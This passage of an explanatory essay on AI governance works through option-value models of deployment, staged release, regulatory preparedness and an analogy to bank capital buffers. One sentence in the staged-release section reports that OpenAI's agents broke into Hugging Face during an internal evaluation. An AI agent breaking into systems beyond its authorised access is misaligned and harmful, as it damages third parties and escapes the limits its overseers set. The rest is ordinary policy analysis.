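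The news must also arrive while there is still a decision to make. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, cites work by Adner and Levinthal on when a sequence of decisions is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a meaningful choice at the end. A government that stops one developer may have no meaningful choice left if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. So q has to be the probability that news arrives before anyone takes the irreversible step.

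When the danger is likely enough, the case for holding back does not depend on expecting to learn more. If its probability were 0.4, the later period would be worth −30 on average and deploying now would be worth −20. Refusing is worth zero, so the government should refuse even if it expected to learn nothing. Information would still be useful, since it could show that the model was safe and allow people to benefit from it. Quasi-option value therefore matters most in arguments with people who believe that a deployment will probably do more good than harm.

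### Deployments that people can withdraw

Now suppose the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and the government can have it withdrawn at no cost as soon as anyone knows that it is dangerous. If the news always arrives in time,

deploying now = 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50.

Releasing a model that its developer can switch off is better than waiting, because people benefit from the model in the first year while researchers study it. Restrictions that make sense for published weights may therefore be a mistake for this kind of model.

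The value of being able to withdraw a model also depends on someone learning in time that they should. If the news arrives in time with probability q, a reversible deployment is worth 20 + 30q. This is always 10 more than waiting, but it falls to 20, the value of an irreversible deployment, if q is zero.

Another advantage of reversible deployment is that the harm itself can provide the signal. Suppose there is no warning, but the first damage reveals the danger and the developer withdraws the model after society has lost 50 instead of 150. Deploying is then worth 10 + 40 − 0.2 × 50 = 40, as much as waiting for news that is certain to arrive. This works for harms that build up gradually, such as a rise in fraud, but not for harms that are complete before anyone can respond.

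### Learning only by using the technology

A government might also learn nothing by waiting, because some harms appear only when people use a technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) contrasts "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms whether or not anyone uses the technology, with learning by doing, in which wider use makes discovery more likely. He was responding to Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who assumed that uncertainty would shrink with time alone and found a reason to delay adoption.

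In the worked example, if people learn only through use, waiting is worth 10 no matter how long the government waits. The table gives the values for both kinds of learning, assuming that news arrives in time if it arrives at all.

| | Nobody can withdraw the model | The developer can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn by waiting** | Deploy 20, wait 40 | Deploy 50, wait 40 |
| **People learn only through use** | Deploy 20, wait 10 | Deploy 50, wait 10 |

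Waiting is better only in the top left cell.

In Gans's own model, harm can begin as soon as people adopt the technology, so they may have to suffer some of it in order to learn. The technology brings a benefit b in each of two periods. With probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If everyone adopts it in the first period, they find out whether it is harmful, and if adoption is reversible they stop. Full adoption is then worth

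b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ, a number below 1, is the weight that people give to the second period. This is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign before δb in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from Gans's own expression for the payoff.)

With a benefit of 10, damage of 30 and no discounting, adoption without learning is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below one third. With learning, the limit rises to one half. A society that puts the probability at 40 per cent expects to lose 2 in the first period but has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 in the second, which is worth 6. Even a moderately pessimistic government might therefore speed up adoption in order to learn.

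Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning by doing has opposite effects on optimists and pessimists. Optimists, who expect the benefits to exceed the damage on average, should adopt less at first, because they can't reverse adoption if the technology proves harmful. Pessimists, who would otherwise adopt nothing, may do best to adopt a little and learn from the results.

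How much use is needed to learn something can matter more than whether any is needed. Fisher and Hanemann raised both questions in 1985, in reply to economists who had noticed that development itself can produce information. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, but scientists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought cases like the forest were often more relevant.

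The worked example shows how much the amount of use can matter. Suppose the government can deploy a fraction x of the technology irreversibly in the first year, with benefits and losses in proportion, and then deploys the rest unless it has discovered a danger. If the chance of discovering a danger is also x, as in Gans's model, the policy is worth

10x + 40 − 30(1 − x + x²) = 10 + 40x − 30x².

The best fraction is two thirds, which is worth about 23, hardly better than deploying everything at once. But if a 5 per cent trial settles the question, the trial is worth 0.5 + 40 − 1.5 = 39, almost as much as learning by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* similarly finds that small pilots can be useful, because a firm learns things from them about its own use of AI that it would not learn by waiting. However, a developer cannot run such a pilot by publishing weights, because anyone with a copy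 can pass it on.

Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Gans expects laboratory results to carry over where the process being studied stays the same in ordinary use, and to be less reliable where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, laboratory tests may not reveal how AI changes students' motivation over several years. Tests of whether a model can advise a weapon-maker are also imperfect, but letting weapon-makers use the model is not an acceptable way to find out.

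Gans's numbers support that distinction. He considered harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he regarded as similar to those of earlier information technology. If the damage in the example were 10,000 instead of 30, learning by using would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below about 0.2 per cent. When harms are catastrophic, the first incident people learn from can do more damage than the technology is worth.

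People can also reduce the possible damage rather than learn more about it. Gans calls this a form of insurance. Suppose better defences cut the possible loss from published weights from 150 to 50. Deploying now is then worth 40 whether or not a warning arrives. Without the defences, the government's best choice is worth 20 if q is one third or less, so the defences are worth up to 20. If the warning is certain, they add nothing, because the government could get 40 by waiting. Measures that limit harm are therefore most valuable where warning is least likely to come in time.

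### When learning justifies less caution

The worked example is about a single yes-or-no decision, but AI also spreads gradually as more hospitals and companies use it. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines gradual choices whose harms accumulate, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit. It considers whether a society that expects scientists to learn more about a risk should be more cautious now than one that faces the same risk but doesn't expect to learn more.

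Better information will let the society match its later behaviour to the true danger, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices today. But it will also take more risk later if scientists find that the danger is small, and less if they find that it is large. This makes its future more uncertain as seen from today, which gives it a reason to save by consuming less now.

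The balance depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists measure how much people dislike gambles by their risk aversion, and how much an uncertain future makes them save by their prudence. Gollier and his co-authors found that, for small risks and risks with only two possible outcomes, the prospect of learning justifies more caution now if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In a common model of preferences, where c is consumption and γ is a number called relative risk aversion,

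prudence = (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion = γ/c,

so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Someone with a γ of exactly 1 would be indifferent to a gamble that had equal chances of doubling and halving their consumption. People who would refuse that gamble have a γ above 1, and for them the prospect of learning is a reason to be less cautious today. Published estimates of γ ran from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence did not settle which case was the normal one.

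Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. In simulations with a γ of 0.5, the prospect of better information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4 when people could reverse their choices, and to below 2 when they could not. With a γ of 1, that prospect made a difference only when people were limited in what they could reverse. With a γ of 2, the two effects conflicted, and the result depended on how much people expected to learn.

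Economists still disagree about how general the case for caution is. Gollier and Treich later concluded in *Option Value and Precaution* that precaution is consistent with the irreversibility effect but has a "weak economic basis" because of the other effects. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* replies that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, though it fails if people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

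Neither side's argument overturns the worked example, where a risk-neutral government faces one irreversible choice. Quasi-option value therefore supports delay most clearly for single steps, such as publishing a model's weights. For the gradual spread of AI through an economy, the better knowledge researchers will have next year could be a reason to go either slower or faster.

### Laws are also hard to reverse

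Opponents of AI regulation have also used this theory, because governments can make irreversible mistakes with laws as well as with technology. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators also hold a real option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. He counts a new rule's effect on the government's freedom to choose later as part of the rule's full value, and argues that rushed state laws could leave people worse off.

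Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, and mentions existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls. If these powers are enough to stop a harmful product, the government loses less by putting off a new law.

Climate economists have long recognised this symmetry. The OECD notes that climate policy involves two irreversibilities, the warming itself and the unrecoverable money spent on preventing it. Gollier and his co-authors cite Charles Kolstad's finding that the prospect of learning can justify less pollution control today if society cannot quickly undo its investment in that control. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting to cut emissions can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly,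 while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favour early action.

The worked example can show what decides between the two uses of the theory. Suppose a law would ban the model until legislators repealed it, and that researchers are certain to discover within the year whether the model is safe. If it is, legislators repeal the law with probability r. If there is no law, the developer deploys at once, and if the model is dangerous, the authorities get it withdrawn in time with probability s. Then

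value with the law = 40r
value without the law = 20 + 30s.

For published weights, s is zero, so the ban is better than no law if r, the chance that legislators repeal it once the model proves safe, is more than one half. If s is one third, r has to exceed three quarters. If s is two thirds or more, no ban can be better than no law, even if legislators are certain to repeal it.

The choice therefore depends on how reliably people can correct each mistake and how serious each would be. A government that waits to legislate may be allowing a deployment that nobody can undo, so calling one option "waiting" does not settle the choice. Rinehart's argument is persuasive for products that authorities can recall, and against bans that would probably outlive the reason for them, but it is weak for published weights, for which s is zero.

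Rinehart's argument also depends on timely warning, because s is high only if every step of the warning succeeds. He accepts part of this when he says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But if the first clear sign of such a risk is the disaster itself, s is zero and the government's option to regulate is worthless.

The argument is even weaker against laws that restrict little. A duty to test models or report incidents burdens developers, but it leaves them free to deploy and may produce the information that Rinehart wants to wait for. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, use real options to reach a more cautious conclusion than Rinehart's. They treat regulation as an investment that governments can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in, and they think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the possible harm is so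 large. In the example's terms, they want laws with a high r, which requires legislators willing to reopen their own decisions.

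## Reversible commitments in AI policy

Legislators who are willing to correct their mistakes may still act too late. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow." Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

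Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted how it would affect the air or social life. Decades later the effects were plain and change was difficult. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people use it widely and build it into their economy. The same process makes the technology hard to change.

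### Decisions that people can correct

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting could solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake can be discovered quickly and at little expense, does little damage, and can soon be put right. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he found in technologies that are hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which the largest AI data centres have.

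He also warned that precautions can create dependence. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built power stations just in case, consumers used more because of the extra supply, and the forecast appeared to have been right. A government that builds computing capacity for fear of falling behind in AI could likewise create the demand that seems to justify it.

Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge considered that kind of prediction impossible. Croy would settle for including some correctable options among those that people develop. His objection is sound against a claim of total ignorance, but AI policymakers are seldom totally ignorant. For example, they can know that a developer cannot recall published weights even if they cannot predict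 a particular harm.

Collingridge's advice also depends on someone discovering the mistake. It replaces the need to predict harm with a need to detect it, and reduces the damage when detection comes late.

### Which AI decisions people can undo

The table ranks common AI decisions roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Decision | How people can undo it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
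| Staged access for selected users | The developer ends their access | Thieves may already have the weights |
| Public release through the developer's servers | The developer withdraws the model | Customers may have come to rely on it |
| Agency rule | The agency issues a new rule | Consultation and lawsuits take months |
| Statute | Legislators amend or repeal it | They need time and a new majority |
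| Treaty | The parties amend it, or one leaves | Amendment needs agreement, and leaving damages trust |
| Dependence of essential services on AI | Services change systems or return to manual work | Staff lose skills, and other systems depend on the AI |
| Publication of weights | Nobody can | Copies remain in use |

A country can sometimes leave a treaty faster than its legislature can repeal a law. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after giving notice, but it could not have restored the treaty alone.

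California's SB 1047 illustrates how a statute can be harder to update than an agency rule. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have had to pass a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much sooner, as earlier drafts had allowed. Legislators probably added the fixed sum to assure small companies that the law would not reach them.

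Decisions can also become harder to undo over time. A developer can withdraw a new model in an afternoon, but perhaps not after a thousand hospitals have built their record-keeping around it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) argues that an institution can correct such a decision only if evidence of a problem reaches someone with the power to change the contract or the deployment, and that person gives a reasoned response that others can review. An advisory panel whose findings never reach the people who control contracts does not meet the first condition.

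### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy of keeping choices open, which they call radical optionality. It rests on four assumptions. First, AI at least as transformative for society as the industrial revolution has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them. Third, governments will have to oversee it to some degree because it will have military as well as civilian uses. Fourth, governments need years to build the capacity to do this well, so they cannot wait until such AI exists.

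They therefore reject leaving AI to the market. Few people would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, and a government that suddenly discovers it must regulate something comparable is likely to do so harshly or incompetently. They also reject detailed restrictions now, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and find rules hard to change once adopted. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

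Their programme for the meantime includes:

- **Reporting duties.** Developers would send sensitive information to a national agency and publish the rest. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Federal law would protect employees who report serious dangers to the government even when nobody has broken a law. California's protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers only staff whose job is to deal with such risks.
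- **Information sharing.** Agencies, allied governments and companies would set up secure channels, with assurances that companies can exchange safety information without breaching competition law.
- **Definitions that agencies can update.** Legislators would let a regulator decide which models count as the most advanced.
- **Evaluations.** Congress would give the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a legal basis, more money and a wider role.

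They also propose better security for model weights and a reserve of outside experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. The strategy is radical because of how much they would spend on it. They think a measure that is 95 per cent likely to be useless would still be worth paying for, provided it does not slow innovation.

Most of this programme is monitoring, and Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate if it "becomes clear that regulation is needed." The strategy still depends on warning, although the warning can come later. If a danger becomes clear eight months before it does harm, a government that has to hire experts and pass a law might need two years to respond. One that already has the staff and an agency with power to change its rules might need six months. If the first clear sign is the harm itself, neither government can prevent it. Of their proposals, only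 securing model weights gives much protection without warning, because it stops thieves from taking a dangerous model even if nobody has realised it is dangerous.

Developers also control much of the information regulators need. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a company that chooses between cheap updates it can reverse and costly changes of direction, and also decides how often to publish signals about performance and safety. In the model, the company publishes less often before a major change. If this theoretical result holds in practice, voluntary disclosure will decline when regulators most need it, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting.

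Agencies may also lack the power to act on a warning. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because governments could abuse them. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War punished Anthropic for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. The fear is reasonable, but Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a well-informed agency might see a danger coming and have no authority to stop it. Winter and Bullock suggest a partial solution, which is to write if-then rules in advance. These rules need no new vote, but they still depend on someone detecting the danger.

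### Testing a model before full release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 preprint by the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, makes a formal case for staged release. In their policy, a regulator first either permits full release or limits the model to a set number of test users. It then uses the results to approve the model for everyone or order its withdrawal.

The paper compares a limit on users with a tax on harm. Developers who are more optimistic than the rest of society will underestimate the tax they will owe and release too much. A regulator could correct for their optimism if it knew what they believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. A limit on users works whatever the developer believes.

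The regulator permits full release at once if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise it chooses the number of testers, m, by weighing what a trial may reveal against the harm it may do. If the regulator gives both periods equal weight, the trial is worth

(m/κ)^α × gN − cm.

The first factor is the chance of learning something, which reaches certainty at κ testers. α is a number below 1 that describes how quickly that chance rises. N is the population, c is the expected net loss per tester, and g is the average later gain per person from an informative trial, counting zero when the results lead to withdrawal. If, for illustration, N = 1,000,000, κ = 100,000, α = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 10, the best trial has 25,000 testers and only a 50 per cent chance of revealing anything.

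If the trial reveals nothing, the regulator keeps the model off the market, because the expected harm still exceeds the benefits. Like a "cannot rule out" rule, the policy therefore depends less on warning. But it protects people this way only if the regulator starts out pessimistic. An optimistic regulator releases the model to everyone and relies on being able to withdraw it.

The result also depends on several favourable assumptions. The first release must be reversible. Otherwise, the model has no trial option and the regulator can only permit or forbid, so the policy offers nothing new for published weights. Harm to other people must grow in proportion to the number of users, so that a small trial does little damage. This is plausible for political polarisation, but a single tester could use a model to make a weapon, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.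 The regulator must also see the trial results and be able to enforce a withdrawal.

Guerreiro and his co-authors note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar trials since Britain began them in 2015. They also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a sign that developers will run trials voluntarily. But in their model, an unregulated developer tends to admit too many testers because it ignores most of the harm to others.

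### Building the means to slow down

A regulator that withdraws one model does not slow the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. thezvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures.

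Like an if-then commitment, the letter lets people who disagree about the danger support the same preparations. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but by one count only 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed it.

The letter argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 5. If a cheat is caught with probability p and the other company immediately resumes racing, cheating is worth

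5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p.

This is less than 3 only if p is above one half, so the companies need a reliable way to check each other's training before an agreement can hold. Nobody can improvise that in a crisis, which is the best reason to start on it before deciding whether to slow down. The companies also need legal permission to coordinate, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products may breach competition law.

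Some people want more than preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger and doubted that security measures could restrain self-improving AI systems. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on companies to establish a pacing framework immediately and to cooperate until safety progress had demonstrably overtaken capability progress.

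### Unused options and temporary rules

An option can be worth having even if nobody exercises it, as a fire brigade is in a year without fires. But it is worthless if nobody would exercise it even when they should. A reader of a shorter essay by Bullock (2026) similarly commented that the harder problem is deciding when to act.

Suppose a need to slow AI development arises with probability p, and the government then acts in time with probability e, avoiding a loss L. If no need arises, it acts anyway with probability f, at a cost C. Preparation costs K, so the option is worth

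peL − (1 − p)fC − K.

With p = 0.1, e = 0.5, L = 1,000, f = 0.1, C = 200 and K = 5, the option is worth 50 − 18 − 5 = 27. If e, the chance of acting in time, falls to 0.2, the option is worth −3. As these illustrative numbers show, better tools may not be worth having if leaders would ignore real dangers and act on false alarms. Bullock admits he cannot promise that governments will never misuse new powers. He and Winter argue that elected politicians can oversee the agencies, and that duties to report and test are hard to abuse. Their argument is weaker for a power to stop training across an industry.

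The fear that temporary rules become permanent has some historical support. In 1961 the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found that British public spending rose after crises and did not return to its earlier level. In 2006 the US Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers permanent. But temporary rules can also expire, as when Congress let a ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004.

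An expiry date helps because the ban then ends unless legislators renew it, whereas an ordinary ban continues until they repeal it. The lawmakers' proposed framework has no expiry date, and companies could argue for years about whether safety had overtaken capability. A ban with a fixed term and a vote on renewal would be easier to end.

Expiry dates can also be too distant. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill that would impose a three-year block on state laws about AI model development. The Senate rejected a ten-year block on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. But even in three years, the length of task that leading models can complete would double nine times if it kept doubling every four months.

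Not every rule should expire automatically, because a deadlocked legislature will let a useful safeguard lapse as easily as a harmful restriction. Automatic expiry suits bans and pauses best. Duties to test models and report incidents should continue, because legislators need that information to decide whether to renew the restrictions.

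## What bank regulators do about crises they cannot predict

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators designed one of their main new tools to be switched on when they saw danger. Many have since added a standing buffer, a margin of safety that banks hold all the time, because warnings could come too late or not at all.

### How bank capital protects other people

A bank funds its loans mostly with money it owes to depositors and other lenders. The rest is shareholders' money, called capital. When borrowers fail to repay, the shareholders lose first, so a bank with loans of 100 and capital of 8 can lose up to 8 and still repay what it owes. The bank lends its capital out rather than holding it as cash, so having more capital means funding a larger share of its loans with shareholders' money, which usually costs more than deposits.

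Regulators set the required amount of capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Before 2008 they concentrated on keeping each bank solvent, which is called microprudential regulation. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole financial system stable.

A step that is prudent for one bank can be harmful when every bank takes it. Suppose each bank must have capital worth 8 per cent of its loans, and each has loans of 100 and capital of 8. If each loses 2 on its loans, it has loans of 98 and capital of 6, which is enough for loans of only 75. A single bank can sensibly cut its lending by 23. If every bank does so, sound businesses cannot borrow, some fail, and the banks lose more.

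Now suppose regulators had required 10.5 per cent in good times. After the same loss, each bank has capital of 8.5. If regulators lower the requirement to 8 per cent, this capital is enough to support loans of 106, and no bank has to cut lending. If the requirement stays at 10.5 per cent and the banks insist on meeting it, each must still cut its lending by 17. The extra capital therefore helps most if regulators release it and banks are willing to use it.

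### A buffer with a trigger

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer in 2010. National authorities require banks to build up this extra capital when lending grows dangerously fast and release it in a downturn. The buffer works much like an if-then commitment triggered by excessive lending.

The committee's guide for setting the buffer uses the credit-to-GDP gap. This is the difference between a country's private debt, as a percentage of its yearly output, and the long-run trend of that percentage. The guide sets the buffer at zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points and at 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets once the gap reaches 10. Between those points,

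buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

If debt stands at 106 per cent of GDP and the trend is 100 per cent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 2.5% × 4/8 = 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of €80 billion would need another €1 billion of capital. The guide is only a reference point, and each country's authorities set the buffer themselves.

Rapid growth in lending has often preceded banking crises, so the gap measures something relevant. But crises are rare, so false alarms can outnumber true ones, as they do with warnings of attack. As a hypothetical example, if a crisis followed 10 of every 100 readings, an indicator that raised an alarm before two thirds of the crises and in 15 per cent of the other cases would give about 7 true alarms and 14 false ones, and miss 3 crises. The missed crises are a bigger problem than the false alarms, which matter less here than in war because a bank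 with more capital than it needs is only somewhat less profitable.

The gap can also signal risk late. According to *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, Denmark changed its approach in 2017 because credit indicators showed a build-up of risk only when it might be too late to act. European banks normally have 12 months to comply after a decision to raise the buffer, so a warning has to come more than a year before the losses. In Lithuania, the gap was inconsistent with other measures of the credit market. The gap can mislead partly because an old boom pushes up the long-run trend, which makes new borrowing look modest for years.

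Even a timely signal might have produced too small a buffer. The Bank of England has estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The maximum in the Basel guide, 2.5 per cent, would have supplied about 50 to 70 per cent of that.

Authorities can also fail to act on the signal. Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, note that the US Federal Reserve had never raised the buffer above zero since adopting it in 2013, despite the long economic expansion of the 2010s. Kress and Zhang, law professors and former Federal Reserve lawyers, attribute this to incentives. An official who raises the buffer in a boom is blamed immediately for slower growth, while the benefit comes later, at an unknown date. Betts found a similar reluctance among political leaders who received warnings of attack.

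The gap could not have warned of Covid-19, because it measures borrowing and the pandemic had nothing to do with borrowing. At the end of 2019, the buffer designed for release in a crisis averaged only 0.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets across the European Union, out of total buffer requirements of 4 per cent. When the pandemic began, regulators in the euro area freed €140 billion of bank capital by relaxing various rules, but only €12 billion of it came from that buffer.

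### Holding the buffer in ordinary times

Britain was the first country to set a "positive neutral" rate, a buffer above zero when risks seem neither high nor low. Denmark and Lithuania took similar approaches in 2017, Ireland in 2018 and the Czech Republic in 2019. Most other European adopters followed from 2021, after the pandemic showed how little capital was available for release.

The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (October 2022) supports these rates but leaves each country free to decide whether to adopt them. It cites the pandemic and recent geopolitical events as evidence that shocks from outside the banking system are unpredictable. It adds that banks may be reluctant to let their capital fall below a required level in a crisis, but may be more willing to lend if the authorities explicitly lower that level.

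By January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted the approach, as the ECB/ESRB report broadly defines it. Most chose a target between 0.5 and 2 per cent, most commonly 1 per cent. Denmark and Norway set no target but build up the buffer early. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) also lists 17 jurisdictions, but it leaves out countries without a target and includes some outside Europe, such as Australia and Hong Kong. Thirteen countries appear on both lists.

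The authorities' reasons closely resemble the orthodox argument about strategic surprise. In the European survey, authorities in 17 countries said they might fail to identify risks correctly, and 17 wanted the buffer in place on time. Fifteen wanted to build it up gradually, and 15 wanted protection against a wider range of large shocks, including wars, natural disasters and technological disruption. The Dutch central bank argued that risks may grow during a seemingly normal period without showing in the data. Poland's authorities treat their neutral rate as protection against risks that noisy data may conceal.

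These regulators still use warnings. Estonia, for example, divides its buffer into two parts. It keeps a base of 1 per cent at all times except during a crisis and the recovery from it, and it raises the other part when credit indicators show growing risk. If the indicators fail, Estonia still has the base. In most countries the standing rate means that banks start from, say, 1 per cent instead of zero, but it does not make the buffer larger at the height of a boom.

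Thirteen countries had not adopted the approach, and seven of those were not considering it. Some objected that European law does not clearly allow a buffer against cyclical risk when such risk is not elevated. The Bank of Spain thought it needed some evidence of emerging risk, so it justified its rate by pointing to a "standard" level of risk in its indicators. Italy's central bank preferred the systemic risk buffer, which can cover almost any danger to the financial system and lets banks build it up on a more flexible timetable. Italy also wants protection against shocks that nobody has forecast, so its disagreement is about which standing buffer to use.

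### What the buffer costs

Capital costs banks money, and they may pass the cost on to borrowers. Lithuania's central bank used three economic models to estimate the effect of a 1 per cent buffer. Over the short and long run together, the estimates were:

| Effect of a 1 per cent buffer | Smallest estimate | Largest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in GDP | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| Fall in total lending | 0.07% | 2.22% |
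| Rise in the interest rate on loans | 0.01 percentage points | 0.15 percentage points |

The effects are small, but the largest estimated fall in GDP is 18 times the smallest. Ireland's central bank uses a formula that shows why this matters:

net benefit = (fall in the probability of a crisis × cost of a crisis) − cost of the extra capital.

Suppose a banking crisis costs 20 per cent of one year's GDP and begins in 4 per cent of years. If the buffer costs 0.01 per cent of GDP a year, it pays for itself by lowering the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.05 percentage points. If it costs 0.18 per cent, it has to lower the probability by 0.9 points, more than a fifth of the risk. A buffer can also make a crisis milder, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

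Assumptions about the crisis matter just as much. In the Irish model, the best level for banks' main capital ratio was 16 per cent if crises permanently reduce output, but 12 per cent if the damage is temporary. Seventeen European authorities said they had compared costs and benefits, but only seven had used a model. The case for a standing buffer therefore rests partly on a judgment that an uncertain but modest yearly cost is worth paying to avoid a much larger loss.

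Regulators can reduce the harm from the buffer by choosing when to introduce it. In a European Central Bank simulation, an increase in required capital did less harm when banks were more profitable and when they had eight quarters to comply instead of four. Banks could then meet the requirement out of profits without cutting lending. Regulators that wait for clear signs of danger lose this advantage because they must ask for more capital in less time.

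### What happened when regulators released it

In March 2020 Norway cut its capital buffer for banks from 2.5 to 1 per cent, and its central bank told banks not to expect any increase to take effect before early 2022. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5 per cent to zero. Britain released its buffer after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and again when Covid-19 arrived, though its authorities could not have predicted either event from credit data.

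These episodes show that regulators can release a buffer quickly in an emergency they did not foresee. They are weaker evidence that the release kept credit flowing, because governments were supporting businesses and households at the same time. In Denmark, the large losses that regulators had feared did not occur, and regulators raised the buffer to 2.5 per cent over three quarters, ending in March 2023. The Basel Committee had found some indications that banks with more spare capital lend more, but this finding does not measure the effect of a single release.

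Banks may also leave the released capital unused. They have to meet several requirements with the same capital, so when regulators relax one, another may still prevent new lending. Bankers who expect to rebuild the buffer soon also have little reason to use it, which is why Norway and Sweden took care to explain how slowly they would restore it. Authorities in the European survey disagreed about whether a standing rate would make banks more willing to use released capital, and more of them expected no effect than an improvement.

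The problem is clearer with a related rule, which requires banks to hold assets they can sell quickly. When Covid-19 struck, policymakers urged banks to draw on these assets to support financial markets, even if that meant falling below the requirement for a while. Banks added to their holdings instead, so the buffer mainly protected the banks themselves, and central banks had to provide emergency support.

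### Stress tests, living wills and the macroprudential myth

Bank regulators have other tools that do not require them to predict when a crisis will happen. In a stress test, supervisors imagine a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would survive it. Some European authorities use milder stress tests to decide how large the neutral buffer should be. Regulators also require resolution plans, often called living wills, which set out how the authorities could close or restructure a failing bank without causing wider damage. Writing the plan can reveal which other firms depend on the bank before it fails.

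Kress and Zhang argue that most of these reforms are macroprudential in name only. They say the main tools adopted since 2008 are "just supersized versions" of rules that regulators had used on individual banks for decades. A typical stress test examines whether one bank can withstand a recession, but not what happens when its troubles spread to other banks and then return to it. The extra capital requirement for the largest banks is closer to macroprudential, since it rises with a bank's importance to the system. But when the Federal Reserve set the size of that requirement, it assumed that the harm from a bank's failure grows in proportion to the bank's importance, while acknowledging that the harm probably grows faster. Kress and Zhang make exceptions for a few rules that act directly on the links between firms, such as limits on a large bank's exposure to any one counterparty.

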